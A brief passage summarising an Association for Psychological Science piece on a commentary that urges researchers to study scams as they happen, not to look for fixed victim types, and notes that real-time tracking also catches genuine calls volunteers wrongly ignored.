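According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, Stanley and Smith's commentary on the review calls for researchers to study scams in real time rather than look for fixed types of victim. Researchers who followed volunteers' calls and messages as they arrived could also record the genuine ones that the volunteers wrongly ignored.
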